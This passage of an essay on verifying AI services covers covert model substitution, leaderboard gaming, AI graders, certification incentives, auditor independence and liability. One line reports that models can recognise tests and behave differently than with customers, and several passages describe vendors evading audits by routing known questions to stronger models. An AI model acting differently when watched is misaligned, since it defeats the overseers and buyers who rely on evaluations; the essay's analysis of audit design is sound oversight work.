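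Buyers could also watch for changes and repeat the full review only when they detect one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that regularly sends a model the same prompts and compares its answers with earlier ones. In controlled tests, the tool detected changes to the model's version, its settings and the software running it. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that ordinary variation between configurations is large enough to cause errors in some methods of this kind. However, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary retest, so even an oversensitive monitor could be useful when retesting is cheap.

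### Cheaper models under the same name

A provider can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it sold. Buyers can easily catch crude substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through three unofficial resellers. A buyer who asked 20 such questions and required at least 13 right answers would distinguish the official service from the resellers about 99 per cent of the time. In the same study, 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints failed a test of which model they were running.

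A compressed copy of the right model is much harder to detect than a different model. Providers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish the writing of full models from that of their compressed copies. It did no better than guessing, although the same kind of software could tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

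Cai and colleagues also tried comparing many answers statistically, but this stopped working when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. A provider could defeat other tests by recognising well-known questions and sending those to the full model.

Some of these substitutions barely reduce quality. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 77.8 per cent when compressed. Compression lowered a smaller Llama model's score on a mathematics test more, from 20 to 15 per cent. A buyer who fails to detect compression has probably overpaid, but has not necessarily received worse answers.

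In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider. A newer method, *API-TAIL*, detects many partial substitutions. The buyer sends 200 requests and uses its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is. For each token (a word or part of a word), it compares the actual surprise, s, with the average the model would expect at that point, H. It then adds up the differences and divides by the expected spread, where σ² is the variance for each token:

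z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

A reply from another model tends to include words that the advertised model would rarely choose, which raises z. Honest providers may run the advertised model with different settings, but this shifts z for all replies together. The method corrects for any such shift, then counts the replies whose z is still above 3. It flags the provider if there are more of these than different settings alone would produce.

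The researchers tested the method on 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, with one reply in ten coming from the substitute. In 13 of them, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged each of 26 services that made no substitution no more than 7 per cent of the time, and the 200 requests cost less than $0.16. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never caught the substitution. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so a retailer cannot use it on an agent that runs on GPT, Claude or Gemini, as most prominent agents do.

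### Tools for comparing hosts

Some developers of open-weight models now help buyers check the companies that host those models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released a tool for this in 2025. The tool is meant to let buyers choose a host by performance as well as cost and speed, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025).

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version, which tests image reading, mathematics and the use of other software. Moonshot says it found a "widespread" difference between its own service and other hosts. It traced many of the complaints it received to incorrect settings, so a host that gives poor answers is not necessarily cheating. Moonshot also competes with these hosts in selling access to Kimi, which gives it a reason to publicise their faults.

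The full set of tests took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Few small buyers would do that much testing, but they could use the public table of results that Moonshot plans to maintain. *Token Arena* (2026) offers a similar comparison across many models. It sends each host 1,024 fixed prompts, compares the replies with those from the developer's own service, and labels the host faithful, drifted, or modified.

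An average can hide rare but large departures from the original model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) therefore measures the average departure and the rare large ones separately, and suggests that the rare ones may matter more in long tasks. This makes sense because when an agent has to complete 50 steps in a row, one bad step can ruin the result.

Secure hardware would give buyers stronger evidence. A provider can run a model in a protected part of a chip that signs a record of which model produced each answer. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the amount of text produced per second by less than 3 per cent. But the provider has to agree to install the system. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with such proof, which would give honest providers a reason to offer it. The record could not show that the model's answer was right.

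### Public rankings

Buyers who can't run their own tests may rely on published scores, which vendors can influence. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

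Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance typically moves a version's rating up or down by ten points (one standard error). The best of 27 equally good versions would then appear about 20 points better than it really was. The vendors of Ontario's AI scribes could also have chosen the best of many results.

Companies can also train their models on the kinds of questions the site's users ask. To test how much this might help, Singh and colleagues added data from the site to a model's training, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. Their findings describe the site in early 2025, and its rules may have changed since then.

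Even an honest ranking of AI systems by users' votes records which answers people prefer, and a voter who doesn't know the right answer may choose the one that sounds more confident or is better written. A retailer would learn more by testing a system with 100 questions about the retailer's own policies, as long as it keeps them private. Once the retailer has sent questions to a vendor's system, the vendor could find them in its records, so a careful buyer would hold some back for later tests.

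Models can also recognise that they are being tested, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), so they may behave differently in tests than with customers.

### One fault, many customers

Say 3,000 customers a month ask a retailer whether they can return sale items. If one of its 200 human agents has misunderstood the rule, about 15 customers get the wrong answer, whereas an AI agent that answers all of them and applies the rule wrongly may misinform all 3,000.

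A fault that affects every customer is also easier to find and fix. A single test question could reveal it, and one correction could fix it for all 3,000. With human agents, the retailer would have to find the one who was wrong.

Individual buyers may not have enough reason to test an AI agent for faults. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same agent, a fault in it costs each of them $500, and finding it takes a $5,000 test. Sharing the cost of one test would save them $495,000 in total, but a retailer that paid for the test alone would lose $4,500. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a public-good problem, in which each firm pays the full cost of its checks while other firms get much of the benefit. The vendor could run the test once for everyone, but it will do so only if it expects to lose sales or have to pay for the errors if it doesn't.

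### AI that grades AI

Software can now score every transcript against the company's policies, but this is better than reading a sample only if the grader can recognise a wrong answer. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers, its choice matched people's more than 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. Today's models are far more capable, but the study measured preferences, and both people and models may choose a wrong answer because it is well written.

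A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Suppose an AI agent handles 100,000 contacts a month and gets 4 per cent of them wrong. The grader catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct answers. The table shows the result.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3,200 | 800 |
| Correct answers | 4,800 | 91,200 |

The grader judges 94.4 per cent of contacts correctly. A grader that passed everything would catch no wrong answers, yet it would be correct on 96 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask what share of wrong answers a grader catches and how many correct ones it flags, rather than how often it agrees with people overall.

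This grader would still save a lot of work. People could check the 8,000 flagged contacts in 400 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 5,000. The buyer can also correct the grader's estimate of the error rate. The grader flags 8 per cent of contacts, twice the true rate of error. If c is the share of errors it catches and f the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, then

error rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

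which gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. The buyer can estimate c and f by having people review a random sample of the contacts that the grader flagged and another of those it passed.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI graders is that they may make the same mistakes as the AI they grade. If the agent and the grader both rely on the same outdated returns policy, the grader will approve every wrong answer based on it. The pass rate can then stay high while the quality of the work falls.

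Suppose the grader shares half of the agent's errors and misses all of those, but catches 80 per cent of the rest. An error rate of 4 per cent then falls to 2.4 per cent, whereas it would fall to 0.8 per cent if the grader caught 80 per cent of all errors. If a second grader has the same blind spots and independently catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors outside them, the rate falls only to about 2.1 per cent.

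A grader built on a different model may share fewer errors. If it shared only a quarter of them, the rate would fall to 1.6 per cent. But switching vendors doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. In a 2025 study of many models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

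People can look for these shared errors among the contacts that the grader passed. In the example with 100,000 contacts, 800 of the 92,000 passed contacts are wrong. A reviewer who reads about 340 passed contacts, which takes 17 hours, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. That error may reveal its cause, such as the outdated page, and so help the buyer find many others.

The buyer can also test the grader with planted errors, for example by taking 60 correct replies, changing one fact in each, and mixing them with ordinary transcripts. If the grader catches all 60, it probably misses no more than 5 per cent of errors like those. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this test can't replace the human sample. Together, these methods answer much of the objection when a person can establish the right answer, but they help less when the people checking would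 make the same mistake as the AI.

### Which buyers can afford to check

Large and small buyers need samples of about the same size, so checking takes a bigger share of a small buyer's savings. The table shows the cost of one review as a share of a month's savings, assuming AI saves the buyer $1 per contact and each review costs $1.50, as before.

| Contacts a month | 60 reviews | 300 reviews | 3,000 reviews |
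|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 90% | Not enough contacts |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

A company with 100,000 contacts a month can easily afford to look for errors as rare as one in 1,000, and could repeat the review after each major update. A company with 10,000 can afford to measure common errors every month, but would probably look for rare ones only before signing a contract or after a major change. A shop with 500 can detect little more than whether an agent is often wrong.

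These figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer can judge an answer in three minutes by looking up a written policy. Three minutes is realistic for questions about refunds, deliveries and opening hours. Software that comes with good tests can take even less time to check.

Summaries of long documents cost far more to check. If a lawyer who charges $150 an hour needs three hours to check a summary of a ninety-page contract, 60 checks cost $27,000. A firm that summarises only 60 contracts a month would have to check every summary to reach that number. It could instead pay a lawyer $4,500 to prepare careful summaries of ten contracts, then use them to test every new vendor and version. Ten contracts can expose an AI that often leaves out important clauses, but will probably miss an AI that does so in one contract out of 100.

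Advice is the hardest kind of work to check. A pension company can test whether its AI quotes tax rules and adds up fees correctly. But it can't look up whether the recommended plan was the best one for a particular customer, and two experts may disagree about that, so checking a larger sample would not solve the problem.

Small buyers can still do some useful checking before they sign. The owner of a shop could spend an hour asking an AI agent 20 questions about returns, including a few that combine two rules. An agent that gets 20 per cent of such questions wrong has only about a 1 per cent chance of answering all 20 correctly. One that gets 1 per cent wrong has an 82 per cent chance, so the owner has to rely on larger customers, the vendor or an outside auditor to find rarer errors.

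## Certificates, audits and who pays the auditor

A shop owner who cannot test an AI agent for rare errors may rely on a certificate from someone who has inspected the vendor. Companies that hired call centres and programmers abroad also relied on certificates, because visits were expensive and revealed little about everyday work. How far they could trust a certificate depended on what the inspector examined and who chose and paid the inspector.

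### What assessors inspect

Outsourcing suppliers commonly offered these assurances to clients.

| Assurance | What the assessor inspects | Whether the assessor tests the supplier's work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, for any business | Whether the firm has documented its way of working and follows it | No |
| Capability Maturity Model (CMM), for software firms | How well the firm plans, documents and measures its projects | No |
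| COPC standard, for call centres | Management methods, and results such as waiting times, accuracy and customer satisfaction | Partly, using mostly the centre's own measurements |
| SAS 70, for firms that process clients' records | Controls that affect the clients' financial accounts | No, only the controls |
| SOC 2, for firms that hold clients' data | Controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over matters such as privacy and accurate processing | No, only the controls |

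Most of these certifications cover a firm's process. *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development* (Arora and Asundi, 1999) explains that assessors concentrated on process because the quality of complex software is hard to measure, and that they assumed a firm with well-defined methods would make a better product.

ISO 9001 lets the firm choose its own methods. An outside auditor checks that the firm has written them down and that its records show staff following them. The standard is meant to reduce variation in quality, which is different from raising the quality itself. A manager at a large software firm in Delhi told researchers that a company could consistently produce low-quality products under ISO.

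The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) has stricter requirements than ISO certification. The Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, developed it for firms that built large systems for the US Department of Defense. It rates firms from level 1 to level 5. A firm at level 1 improvises. At level 2 it can repeat an earlier success on a similar project, and at level 3 it has documented methods for the whole organisation. Experts whom Arora and Asundi interviewed thought an ISO certificate was worth roughly level 2.

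SAS 70 was an American auditing standard from 1992. An accountant judged whether a supplier, such as a payroll processor, had suitable controls. In the fuller version, the accountant also tested whether those controls had worked over several months. In 2011 the accountants' professional body replaced SAS 70 with SOC 1, which serves the same purpose, and SOC 2, which covers security and related matters. A SOC 2 auditor might take a sample of employees who had left and check that the supplier had cancelled their passwords. This tests the supplier's security, but not whether its employees give customers the right answers.

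COPC comes closest to certifying results. Large buyers of call-centre services helped write its standard in the 1990s, and a centre has to show its results as well as its processes. But COPC also sells advice to call centres, which gives it a reason to keep them happy.

### What certificates did for Indian software firms

Arora and Asundi studied 95 Indian software firms, which together earned more than 60 per cent of the industry's revenue in 1997. About half had an ISO certificate. The researchers also interviewed managers at more than 20 firms and 12 of their American clients.

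They looked for two effects of certification. If certification improved the software, clients should have paid more for each programmer's work. If it only persuaded clients to hire the firm, the firm should have grown without charging more.

The effect on growth was much stronger. The median firm had 200 programmers and revenue of $3.1 million. The researchers' lower estimate was that one more year of certification meant 62 more programmers and $1.4 million more in revenue. Their higher estimate was 117 more programmers and $3.4 million more in revenue.

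Both figures were larger than the researchers expected, and the higher one is doubtful. To allow for firms choosing whether to seek a certificate, the researchers calculated it by comparing firms according to whether they were publicly traded and whether they were founded after 1992. This method works only if these two traits affect growth solely through certification, but a publicly traded firm can also grow by using shareholders' money to hire programmers.

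Certification had almost no direct effect on price in these estimates. Larger firms earned somewhat more per programmer, so growth may have raised average revenue per programmer by 7 to 15 per cent. Managers admitted clients rarely agreed to pay more for quality, and clients confirmed this.

The certificate got a small firm considered. An official of the trade association said many foreign companies asked for a list of the 20 to 25 largest firms plus every firm with a certificate. A young firm could get onto that list cheaply. Auditors charged about $1,000 a day and took four days to inspect a firm of 200 people, which typically earned $5 million to $6 million a year. Preparing for the audit cost more than the audit itself.

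Besides looking at the certificate, most of the clients ran their own tests before accepting the software, and they kept their most important projects at home. A buyer of AI who treats a certificate as a substitute for testing relies on it more than these clients did.

A later study of the CMM, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* (Gopal and Gao, 2009), found a similar pattern in data from 1997 to 2002. Firms with lower costs and firms that exported more were more likely to seek a CMM certificate. After certification, their exports rose, but their cost structure did not improve. Gopal and Gao conclude that the certificate worked mainly by showing clients what a firm could already do.

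An earlier version of the study, Gao and Gopal's *To CMM or Not to CMM?* (2007), covered 66 firms and reported that costs improved too, so the finding on costs was fragile. Neither version measured faults in the software. The 2007 paper does cite studies of individual projects that linked CMM methods to better quality and higher productivity. The methods probably helped where programmers used them, but a client could not tell from the certificate whether programmers would use them on its own project.

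### When most firms have a certificate

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a costly signal can separate good sellers from bad ones if the good ones can acquire it more cheaply. Suppose a certificate is worth $200,000 in extra profit. It costs a well-run vendor $100,000 and a badly run one $300,000, because the badly run one has to reorganise. Only the well-run vendor will get it. If the badly run vendor's cost falls to $150,000, both will, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

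Arora and Asundi note that the popularity of ISO certificates attracted many consultants who helped firms obtain them. The number of certified Indian software firms rose from 16 in 1994–95 to 89 in 1997–98, and by 1999 some managers thought the certificate had lost much of its value as a signal. The same may happen faster with AI certificates, since a language model can draft a risk policy in minutes.

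Gao, Gopal and Agarwal (2010), in *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, found that a CMM certificate raised a firm's exports more when few of its competitors had one. It also helped more when the firm offered varied services or was located away from other software firms.

The result about competitors is consistent with the certificate becoming a weaker signal of quality, but it would also appear if the certificate were perfectly accurate. When every rival meets the same standard, meeting it gives no firm an advantage, but clients still benefit from knowing that all the firms meet it.

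A certificate's value to a buyer depends mainly on the share of bad vendors that also get one. Suppose half of all vendors are good and all the good ones have a certificate. If a fifth of the bad ones also have it, a certified vendor is good 83 per cent of the time. If four-fifths of the bad ones have it, the figure is 56 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent for vendors as a whole.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

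How many bad vendors pass inspection depends partly on the inspector's incentives. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied these incentives in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 licensed sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

Most of the sites also service and repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, much less than a site can earn from a regular customer. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, might spend $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and about half of that is typically gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same site the next year.

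On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. The pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional site within 0.2 miles, which Bennett and colleagues equate with passing one in every 100 cars that should fail. The estimate rose slightly when they controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

The state also had 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility, and so had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make these sites more lenient, which suggests that the leniency in areas with many garages did not come from mechanics learning tricks from each other. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages, and had the most effect on new sites, which needed customers.

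Each rival has a small effect. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Competition between neighbouring sites explains only a small part of this fraud.

Licensing and supervision did not prevent the leniency. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every site. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

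In the laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues, fixed prices reduced fraud because sellers then competed by treating customers well. In New York's vehicle emissions inspections, however, treating customers well could mean helping them cheat, because the customers who chose the inspector wanted a pass and other people breathed the exhaust.

An AI vendor that hires a certifier has a similar reason to prefer a lenient one. Unlike drivers, it also has a reason to choose a strict one, because buyers may give more weight to a certificate from an assessor known for failing applicants. Credit ratings, which the borrower pays for and investors read, are therefore a closer comparison. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose and became less accurate when a third large agency entered the market. The agencies competed on leniency even though investors were reading the ratings.

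### Changing who pays in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

Plants chose and paid their own auditors, though the rules seemed strict in other ways. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

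This is a clear case of price competition driving out checking, but it differs from markets where buyers cannot see quality. The plants wanted a cheap and favourable report, so they were not fooled into buying a bad audit.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
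| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements by a second team | None announced | An unannounced check on 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent.

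Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

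The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Even with repeat measurements, an auditor whom the plant could dismiss would have a reason to stay lenient. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

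The higher fee added 21,000 rupees to the cost of each audit, or about $420 at the researchers' exchange rate, and the repeat measurements added more. Study funds covered both. A permanent scheme would need another source of money, such as a compulsory charge on every plant.

### Certificates for AI

In late 2026, a company that wants to reassure buyers of its AI can choose among several certificates and reports, but it hires the assessor for each one.

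ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 9001 to AI. An assessor checks whether a company has AI policies, assesses the risks and possible harms, assigns responsibility for them, and keeps records. The company has to plan how it will test its systems, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could decide to put 50 questions to each new version of its agent and release any version that gets 40 right. The assessor might question such a low bar, but the vendor would still be following its plan if a fifth of the answers were wrong.

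AI vendors use SOC 2 reports much as outsourcing firms did. The reports help a retailer judge whether a vendor will protect its customers' data, and a buyer that ignores them takes an avoidable risk, as Ontario did when it approved AI scribes without outside security reports. But a vendor with excellent security can still sell an agent that misstates the refund policy. A SOC 2 report can optionally cover accurate processing, but even then the auditor tests the vendor's controls and does not check a sample of the agent's answers.

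The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI, designed AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents launched in 2025. It goes further because testers try out the agent itself as well as reviewing policies and records. They look for faults such as invented answers, harmful replies and misuse of other software, and they repeat the tests while the certificate is in force.

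Even a good test of an agent may not show how well it will work for a particular buyer. An agent that answers accurately from a tester's documents will still mislead shoppers if a retailer gives it an outdated returns page. A vendor may also change the model between tests. A certificate based on technical tests can spare a small retailer much of the work of comparing vendors, but the retailer should still try the agent with questions about the store's own policies.

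### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to show that high-risk AI systems meet its standards before selling them. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or set prices for life and health insurance. Companies must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, test their systems, and tell those who deploy a system how accurate it is.

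For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own system by reviewing its records and tests, then signs a declaration that the system complies. An outside assessor, called a notified body, assesses some systems that identify or classify people by their faces or other physical features, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But a notified body has more power than most private certifiers. It can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's, and it can demand access to the training data and the model when it needs them.

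This table compares the Act's two routes with the private schemes.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Are the AI's outputs tested? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company seeking the certificate | By the company, to its own plan | Policies, records and staff |
| SOC 2 | The vendor | Not normally | Records of controls and the systems they cover |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor | By outside testers | The working agent, policies and records |
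| EU self-assessment | No outside assessor | By the provider | Regulators can demand records |
| EU notified body | The provider | By the provider, and by the assessor if it is not satisfied | Records, and the data and model if necessary |

A European breast implant scandal shows how an assessor can approve a process and miss a dangerous product. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves, though they had to act on signs of a problem. Newer EU medical device rules require surprise visits.

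None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay gives companies and assessors time to prepare, and some of the technical standards they need were not ready. Until then, a bank that buys an AI system to assess loans will not receive the accuracy figures the Act would require unless it asks for them in the contract. An ordinary AI customer-service agent will not need this assessment even after 2028. For such an agent, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with AI.

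### When the auditor needs the company's permission

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

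Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on missing evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

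The redactions make it harder for readers to check the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. On one index of test scores, progress accelerated 1.9 times among Anthropic's own models, but 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. To decide which figure is most accurate, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

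Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. He thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, but suggests that Congress obtain the full version. That would be a little like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, since someone the company had not chosen could check the auditor's reading of the evidence.

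METR does not appear to have been lenient. In May 2026, it published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence (METR, 2026).

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

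METR can be critical partly because it has other sources of money. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

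Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic is not enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with ties that close.

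The objection about access is harder to answer than the one about friendships. METR could assign different people, but it cannot make Anthropic admit them. In Gujarat, the law required the plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that refused. Even so, about three in ten plants in the study submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or the rule did not cover them.

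METR was measuring the pace of research, not whether customers get correct answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether advanced AI might escape human control, so auditors have few standard claims to verify. Customer service is much easier to audit. A retailer's policy determines whether a shopper can return a sale item, and an auditor can pose as a shopper to check what the agent says about it, without needing the vendor's training data or permission.

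### Licensed auditors and random assignment

Some proposals would put private auditors under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required results, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

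Licensing can exclude unskilled auditors, and competition may lower the cost of an audit. But New York's emissions-testing sites were licensed and Gujarat's auditors were qualified, and both still favoured the people who chose them. If AI companies can pick any licensed auditor, the government will have to check the auditors' results often enough to make leniency risky.

Assigning auditors at random would address the problem more directly. Vendors of customer-service agents could pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and a regulator or a group of large buyers could assign the auditors. Each auditor would ask the agent the same kinds of questions, and a second auditor would repeat some audits without warning.

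Repeating an audit would be much cheaper for AI than for a factory. At the earlier figure of $1.50 per answer reviewed, marking 300 answers costs $450, so repeating one audit in five adds an average of $90 per audit. Suppose the first auditor reports three errors in 300 answers and the second finds 15 in another 300 of the same kind. If both audited the same version of the agent, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 repeated audits, so the difference would justify an investigation. The second audit would have to take place before the vendor changed the model.

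The auditors should also use ordinary customer accounts, because a vendor that recognised an auditor's account could send the auditor's questions to a better model. Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, since they knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution equipment that day.

Writing good questions and keeping them secret would cost more than marking the answers. Audits of legal summaries or pension advice would cost even more, because experts would have to mark the answers.

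Someone must also act on the audit results. Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish bad readings. An AI vendor has less to fear from a published error rate if buyers ignore it. Large buyers would therefore have to refuse agents whose error rate exceeds some limit, or the vendor would have to pay for the errors.

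## Liability, warranties and insurance

If AI vendors had to pay for errors, buyers would not need to understand error rates or compare certificates. A shopper who can't judge an AI agent's answers still benefits if the retailer checks them to avoid paying for mistakes. Liability worked well in the 2011 laboratory experiment, where software enforced it, but in a real market somebody has to notice the failure and make a claim.

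### When liability gives sellers a reason to check

A seller pays for a failure only if someone discovers it and traces it to its cause, and if the seller has the money. The retailer's agent gets 4 per cent of answers wrong, and each wrong answer costs a shopper $50, so the average loss is $2 per contact. Suppose the law makes the retailer responsible for all of it. If shoppers discover 60 per cent of the wrong answers, prove the cause of 60 per cent of those, and collect the money in 60 per cent of the cases they prove, the retailer pays about 22 per cent of the loss, or $0.43 per contact. That is less than the $0.50 per contact it would cost to check every answer, so the retailer still doesn't check.

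The table shows how the incentive shrinks as fewer errors lead to payment.

| Wrong answers that lead to payment | Retailer's expected cost per unchecked contact | Does a $0.50 check pay? | Payment per proven error that would restore the full incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | Yes | $50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | Yes | $100 |
| 25% | $0.50 | Breaks even | $200 |
| 10% | $0.20 | No | $500 |
| 2% | $0.04 | No | $2,500 |

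The last column follows a rule that A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommended in 1998. If one error in ten leads to payment, the seller should pay ten times the loss. But a court would need to know how many errors stay hidden, which is hard to establish for a credence good.

Liability deters a vendor less when the vendor has too little money to cover the damage, even if every failure is discovered. Suppose a start-up worth $5 million sells an agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would cost its clients $100 million. A test that would find the fault costs $200,000, much less than the expected loss of $1 million. But the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000, and it skips the test. A vendor worth $100 million would run the test because it could lose the full $100 million.

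In the duopoly model of Zhang and colleagues, liability reduces the extra cost of high quality from c to c − md, where d is the harm that better AI prevents per query and m reflects how much of that harm a low-quality vendor has to pay for. This reduction doesn't depend on how well buyers recognise quality, so liability is most useful where buyers are worst at judging it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend liability where undetected errors are costly and traceable. These conditions can conflict, because people rarely trace an error they haven't detected. Liability therefore suits AI that prepares tax returns better than AI that recommends pension plans, because an inspector may find a tax mistake years later, but perhaps nobody will ever find a mistake in a pension recommendation.

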